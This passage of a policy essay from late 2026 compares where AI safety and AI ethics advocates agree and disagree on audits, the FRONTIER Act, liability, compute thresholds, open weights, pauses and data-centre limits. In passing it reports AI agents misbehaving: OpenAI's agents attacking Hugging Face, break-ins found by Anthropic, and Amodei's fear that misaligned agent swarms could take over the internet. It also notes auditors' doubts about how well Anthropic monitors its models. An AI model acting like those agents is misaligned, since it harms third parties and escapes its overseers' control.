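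METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report was more limited still. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would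 suppose.

This reasoning could lead a safety researcher to want what Singh wants. While a model is too weak to do much damage, an auditor can reassure the public by testing it. Once it is strong enough to do so, the reassurance has to come from the company's safeguards, which depend on how people behave. The disagreement over what to audit should therefore shrink as capabilities grow. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) starts from a similar position and makes it a design requirement that assessors look at both how a system is built and the outcome.

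Access has improved since. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The first results, in November, were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, but that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Safety researchers might accept that reason, since they fear a faster race, among other things, but critics who think talk of danger is a way to escape scrutiny have no reason to accept it.

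METR used its position to disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Preparing for an evaluator can also be useful in itself. Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins while gathering transcripts to send to METR.

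Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges points out that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at those companies. METR discloses both facts. An accountant with such ties would normally have to step aside. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, overlooks pending job offers and recent employment at the company under review. These are standard complaints about auditing in any industry, and legislators could address most of them without settling whether AI is dangerous.

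#### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require model cards, risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The audits would cover a company's conduct if auditors check whether it follows its risk-management plan. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill's outside reviews in September.

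These audits would offer little to people who campaign on discrimination, because the bill is aimed at catastrophic risk. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Those standards are contentious because of the bill's origins, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces to the broader Great American AI Act. That draft combined audits of the leading laboratories with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

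Some safety advocates have the same objection. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than no law, given how much state law it would override. People on both sides therefore want federal audits but would resist giving up state laws to get them.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Even if the FRONTIER Act passes, somebody has to act on what the auditors find. Diakopoulos argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that an audit produces information but guarantees nothing by itself. OpenAI's staff, for example, had information in May and June.

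### Legal liability

The pause letter asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", and the reply from Gebru's group made a similar demand. After the Hugging Face incident, Nguyen and colleagues urged investigators to start from managers' decisions, and Kapoor and Narayanan called on policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

For people who fear a catastrophe, liability is useful but can't be the main defence. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Liability can still help by making small accidents expensive enough that companies take care to avoid large ones. People concerned with wrongful arrests or unfair loan decisions value liability largely because it compensates victims. But victims may never learn that software made the decision, and many lose too little to justify paying a lawyer.

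An incident like the one at Hugging Face also raises the problem of foreseeability. In an ordinary negligence case, a company is in a stronger position if it can say that nobody could have predicted the harm, which is why Nguyen and colleagues object to talk of misaligned agents. But the safety community's warnings could help a plaintiff, because a company that has published long documents about how its agents might misbehave will struggle to claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

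The EU has gone further than the United States. Its revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member governments have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. A person injured by defective software will not have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI cases easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so European liability law now helps victims of accidents more than victims of bias.

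Congress has passed no general AI liability law, so American plaintiffs rely on ordinary negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. Those laws still have force. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, none of which required an AI statute.

### Shared topics and joint campaigns

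Some systematic evidence suggests that the two communities care about the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers available by July 2025. Of these, 1,770 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 were on AI safety, many of them from a list of 35 laboratories and other organisations. They listed the risks each field studies, and one of the two researchers assigned each paper up to three categories after reading its title and abstract.

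In the papers reviewed, both communities are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but they often use the same word for different work. Ethics researchers who write about explanation tend to ask whether a person who is refused a loan can understand and contest the decision, while safety researchers try to work out what is happening inside the model. On governance, ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is accountable, and safety researchers want systems to be technically reliable. Other topics hardly overlap, since only ethics researchers wrote much about software that manages workers, and only safety researchers about AI that improves itself.

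The wording of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers over the years. This might mean that the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest it could instead be because researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools.

People in the two communities can study the same topic, such as transparency, without working together on policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they did not examine ties between the communities, so evidence of those ties has to come from campaigns. The clearest case is the October 2022 letter to the European Parliament, in which the Future of Life Institute and digital rights groups jointly asked legislators to impose specific duties. The mixed list of supporters for SB 53 shows only that the organisations wanted the same bill.

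The "safe harbor" letter, which called for legal protection for outside testers, also drew support from both communities. A later Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop called for the same protection, and Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, cites both biased decisions and bioweapons as reasons for outside testing.

The safety community's allies in the campaigns over legislation are mostly unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups, many of which have not declared a view on AGI. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, Singh, and Nguyen and colleagues all asked for more scrutiny of AI companies, but in separate documents.

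The table sets out the five measures as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who asks for it | Safety reason | Present-harm reason | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Mowshowitz; Gebru and Bender's 2023 reply | Outsiders can check a company's case that its models are safe | People can find out what a model learned from and whom it fails | Safety plans and data summaries in California; data summaries in the EU |
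| Incident reporting | Sponsors of SB 1047; Matias and Zhang | Near misses warn of worse to come | Victims need a public record | California and the EU; New York from January 2027; no federal statute |
| Whistleblower protection | *A Right to Warn*; AI Now's 2018 report | Many severe risks break no existing law | Workers should have a say in what they build | Some employees in California; contractors too in the EU |
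| Independent audits | METR; Singh | Companies can't be trusted to grade their own models | Managers should answer for their decisions | Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City; outside model evaluations in the EU's voluntary code; FRONTIER Act pending |
| Liability | The 2023 pause letter; Nguyen and colleagues | Costly accidents make companies careful | Victims get compensation, and companies can't blame the machine | Ordinary law in the US; no-fault claims for injury and damage under the EU directive, due in national law by December 9, 2026 |

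## Which safety measures divide them?

Both communities want AI companies to disclose more and to pay for the damage they do. They agree much less about measures that limit what a company may train, publish or build. Most of this disagreement is over four measures: compute thresholds, controls on open models, pauses and bans, and limits on data centres. Forecasts about AGI matter a good deal in the dispute over pauses and somewhat in the one over open models, but hardly at all in the one over data centres.

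### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to a model once its training passes a set number of arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that number with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

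The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

A model trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations uses nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but falls well under the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Biden's repealed order. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same text, would need about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds. Its developer would have to train it on 41 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

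In her July 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that smaller models are not always weaker. New models kept beating older ones many times their size, she noted, because developers had learned to choose better data and to improve a model after its main training. A fixed threshold for training computation would therefore catch some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. She wanted thresholds that moved with the field, alongside more direct measures of risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that year as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Hooker's objection applies to a filter too, if the models that deserve a closer look are no longer the ones that took the most computation to train.

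By December 2026 her objection looked stronger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The count includes reinforcement learning, and some of these models had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Most 2026 Claude models would therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, but the law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model.

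California can adjust SB 53, which directs the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. In November the state published further plans, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

Kaplan's disclosure also changes how the dispute over a safety bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress looks. The bill leaked in October, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). At the end of November he added that leading models take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the threshold, so small developers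 would bear costs meant for large companies (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

Judging by Kaplan's figures, the threshold may be low simply because 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed most of Anthropic's own new models. Anthropic knew this in October, but Sacks probably didn't, and it is reasonable to suspect a company that drafts rules for its competitors. He may still be right about the very largest models. If so, models near the frontier differ tenfold or more in training computation, and no single threshold will suit them all.

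Sacks thinks AGI is overhyped and Anthropic expects it, but they are arguing about costs for start-ups. Beliefs about AGI matter mainly because someone who expects AGI to come from a new method has less reason to trust a regulatory threshold.

Some people who want limits are already looking for another measure to base them on. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each laboratory would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One difficulty is that models learn to write code and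 solve science problems largely through reinforcement learning, after pretraining loss is measured, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

### Open weights and licences

A model's weights are the parameters set by its training. Once a company publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, study it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company can't undo the release. Under a licensing system, a government would decide who may train or release a powerful model. People who favour nonproliferation usually want some control over both training and release.

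The argument for restricting open-weight models is most persuasive in biology. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, but developing a vaccine takes months and vaccinating a population takes longer. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one malicious user in a million might be enough to cause an outbreak. A government that waits for proof of harm before restricting such a model will act too late, because the weights will already be on thousands of computers. The argument doesn't require AGI, since a system that knew a great deal of biology and nothing else might be dangerous enough.

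Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part. Kaplan's figures support their expectation. Running at 40% of their top speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, would complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three months. Many governments and large companies could afford that, so a rule based on the assumption that only three or four laboratories can build such a model would soon be out of date.

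People in the safety community noticed the same problem. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Someone pointed out in reply that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, so the most dangerous abilities may still need more computation than a hidden project could manage. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so an international pause couldn't last as long.

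Both sides also argue about the consequences of being wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The likely harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and a law that concentrates control of AI could add to them. A supporter of nonproliferation can reply that a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, whereas nobody can recall a published model. This is a good reply, but it overlooks that companies with licences will lobby to keep them scarce. The choice depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, so beliefs about advanced AI affect the dispute over open models.

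The fear that licensing would entrench large companies does not depend on any forecast about AGI. If a licence cost $10 million in tests and legal fees, a company with revenue of $50 billion could easily afford it, but a university laboratory would give up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accuses Dario Amodei of supporting only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making every company adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

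Sacks thought Anthropic's leaked bill would reach too many companies, while safety advocates thought it would give officials too little power over the ones it reached. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. The advocates have a point, since officials would have to show before release that a model could do damage on that scale, and the best evidence would usually be damage it had already done.

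People's views on AGI don't reliably predict their views on open models either. Yann LeCun, who has long championed open models, calls an AI takeover science fiction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September that "AGI has arrived," around the time the company bought Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion, according to *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026). Nvidia benefits from open models whatever Huang believes about AGI, because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run them.

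Critics of corporate power disagree about open models. Some value them because outsiders can inspect them without a company's permission. But in 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that "open" AI does little to spread power while a few companies control the computing resources needed to build and run it at scale. Someone persuaded by them might oppose licensing and still expect little benefit from open weights.

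### Pauses and bans

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not sign this one, which sought to prohibit a goal that some of them openly pursue.

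At least one prominent skeptic of the AI boom, the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu, did sign. In 2024 he had estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. His signature doesn't imply that he expected superintelligence soon, since a person can think a project is unlikely to succeed and still want the public to have a veto over it.

#### Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier"

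Amodei rejects a ban but wants companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he became more cautious because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

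His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for one. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people very well, so researchers would have had little to study during it. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. He adds that slower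 progress would leave more time for public debate, a reason that might appeal to people who don't share his fears.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He says the White House has endorsed steps like his embedded evaluators in an agreement it calls the Accord on Super Intelligence.

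#### Why skeptics refuse or join

Skeptics have objected to both the ban and the slowdown, but seldom by arguing that AGI is far away. Sinha objects to the vocabulary, and complains that safety fears have taken over discussion of AI about once a year since the 2023 letter. Sinha recommends treating AI the way the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats privacy, as a cluster of different problems with no single essence. A law against superintelligence would instead centre on one contested idea.

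Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and calls the proposals "potentially good ideas", but he doesn't trust the industry to police itself. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fifth of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Amodei has partly answered this objection, since he had already asked governments in the September essay to require other companies to accept evaluators, and he proposes a law in the November one. But a company that helps write the law still has a lot of influence over which of its own practices become compulsory for other companies.

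Shultz, a skeptic, admits that a mathematical breakthrough in September made him waver in his doubts about the technology. He still distrusts the AI companies, particularly Anthropic's leaders, and he wants harder evidence from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about extinction. Better benchmark scores won't persuade him to support a slowdown that the companies design.

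Kapoor and colleagues object on more theoretical grounds. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics share its belief that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome every obstacle in society, and so treat slowing capabilities as the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they think the larger job is to strengthen institutions, which a pause doesn't do by itself.

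Skeptics may also support a delay just because they think companies are releasing products too fast, as several signatories of the 2023 letter did. Gary Marcus doubts that language models lead to AGI but accepts that a long pause may prove necessary.

#### Can it make sense to oppose banning the impossible?

Even if superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it could affect ordinary AI work, depending on what the ban covers. A law against perpetual-motion machines would affect nobody if it punished only people who succeeded in building one. But it would affect engineers building ordinary engines if it also punished attempts, or let inspectors into any workshop that might be making one.

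A ban on superintelligence would have to work in the second way, because people who fear superintelligence want to stop it before it exists. Officials would need to inspect laboratories, track chips and decide which research was leading toward superintelligence. They would also need a definition of superintelligence, and an early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill used one broad enough to cover systems that only match people. So even someone certain that superintelligence is impossible may reasonably oppose the bill.

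Skeptics may also oppose a ban for reasons that have less to do with law. A ban signals to investors that Congress takes the companies' boldest promises seriously, which is free advertising if those promises are false. A company might also argue that its hiring software should be left alone because it is plainly not superintelligent. A skeptic who thinks AGI is a sales pitch may prefer consumer protection law, the usual remedy for false sales claims.

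Skeptics can still support some bans. They would give up little by backing a narrowly drafted one, and doing so could win them allies on matters they care about more. Such a ban would also take away the goal that companies use to justify enormous spending. Limits on AI that improves itself, like those in the new California package, are harder to dismiss as aimed at something imaginary, because they apply to work that laboratories say they are already doing. Someone who expects that work to fail will still see little point in restricting it, so forecasts matter more in this dispute than in any of the others.

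### Limits on data centres

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts the number of states at thirteen. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Elsewhere, voters banned construction or halted planned projects. Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against data centres.

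Campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where people are already angry, so these results don't show that 77% of Americans would vote the same way. Still, the industry lost all but one of about 40 contests, which fits polls that find most Americans opposed to a data centre near them.

Citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. In Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group called Conserve Ohio supported charter changes in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with over 70% of the vote. Mahoney traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Elon Musk's xAI over pollution from its data centre. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. *Data centers were on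 the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' concerns. Neither Ruddock nor Mahoney mentions an AI safety group among the organisers, or anyone who campaigned on whether AGI is possible.

People with opposite views of AGI can support the same limit on data centres. People who think AGI is hype worry that households will pay for power lines and power stations to serve a boom that may collapse. People who fear superintelligence may want fewer data centres because companies need them to train and run advanced models. Bernie Sanders's draft moratorium bill quotes the safety community's open letters to make the case against superintelligence, but many people would support it because of their electricity costs. Residents who have never thought about AGI may support a limit just to avoid the noise.

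Opponents of a data center would disagree about what counts as success. If a company abandons a site in Ohio and builds in another state, the Ohio resident has won, but a campaigner against pollution may have to start again in the next town. Someone worried about superintelligence has gained almost nothing, because the same chips will train the same models elsewhere. Local bans are therefore a weak way to slow AI down, especially if companies can now build leading models with less computation than outsiders had thought.

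Statewide moratoriums would have a larger effect, and several politicians who won in November want them, including the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Ending it then could split the coalition. Many residents will have what they wanted once companies have to pay for their own power and control their pollution, but people who supported the moratorium to slow down training will not. The new rules might make data centres easier to build, because neighbours would no longer object.

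### Which disputes could evidence settle?

Each dispute mixes questions that evidence about AI progress could answer with questions that it couldn't.

| Dispute | Evidence about AI progress could show | It could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | How well training computation predicts dangerous abilities | How much of the cost small developers should bear |
| Open weights and licences | How soon open models catch up, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders | Whether a few companies or a government should control access |
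| Pauses and bans | Whether AI can improve itself without much human help, and whether safety research makes good use of extra time | Whether to let companies set the pace, and who may take risks on everyone's behalf |
| Data centres | How much computing capacity future models will need | Who pays for the power, and whether a town may refuse |

The dispute over thresholds is the easiest to settle with evidence. If small models began to match the largest ones on tests of hacking or biology, both communities would have reason to abandon thresholds based on training computation. Evidence about recursive self-improvement could also change minds about pausing, perhaps even those of Narayanan and Kapoor. The case for a speed limit would be much stronger if AI agents began producing research that expert reviewers accepted, and weaker if they repeatedly failed to do so over several years.

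Knowing whether AGI was one year or fifty years away would not settle the data centre votes, which are about local concerns such as electricity bills and farmland. Karpf's complaint does not depend on the timeline either, because he objects to companies choosing their own supervisors.

Legislators face what *Trust but Verify* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* argues that laws like SB 53 can produce the missing evidence. But SB 53 requires model-specific reports only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which limits what officials learn. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter who tracks these figures closely said he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He revised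 his estimate after Anthropic chose to publish information.
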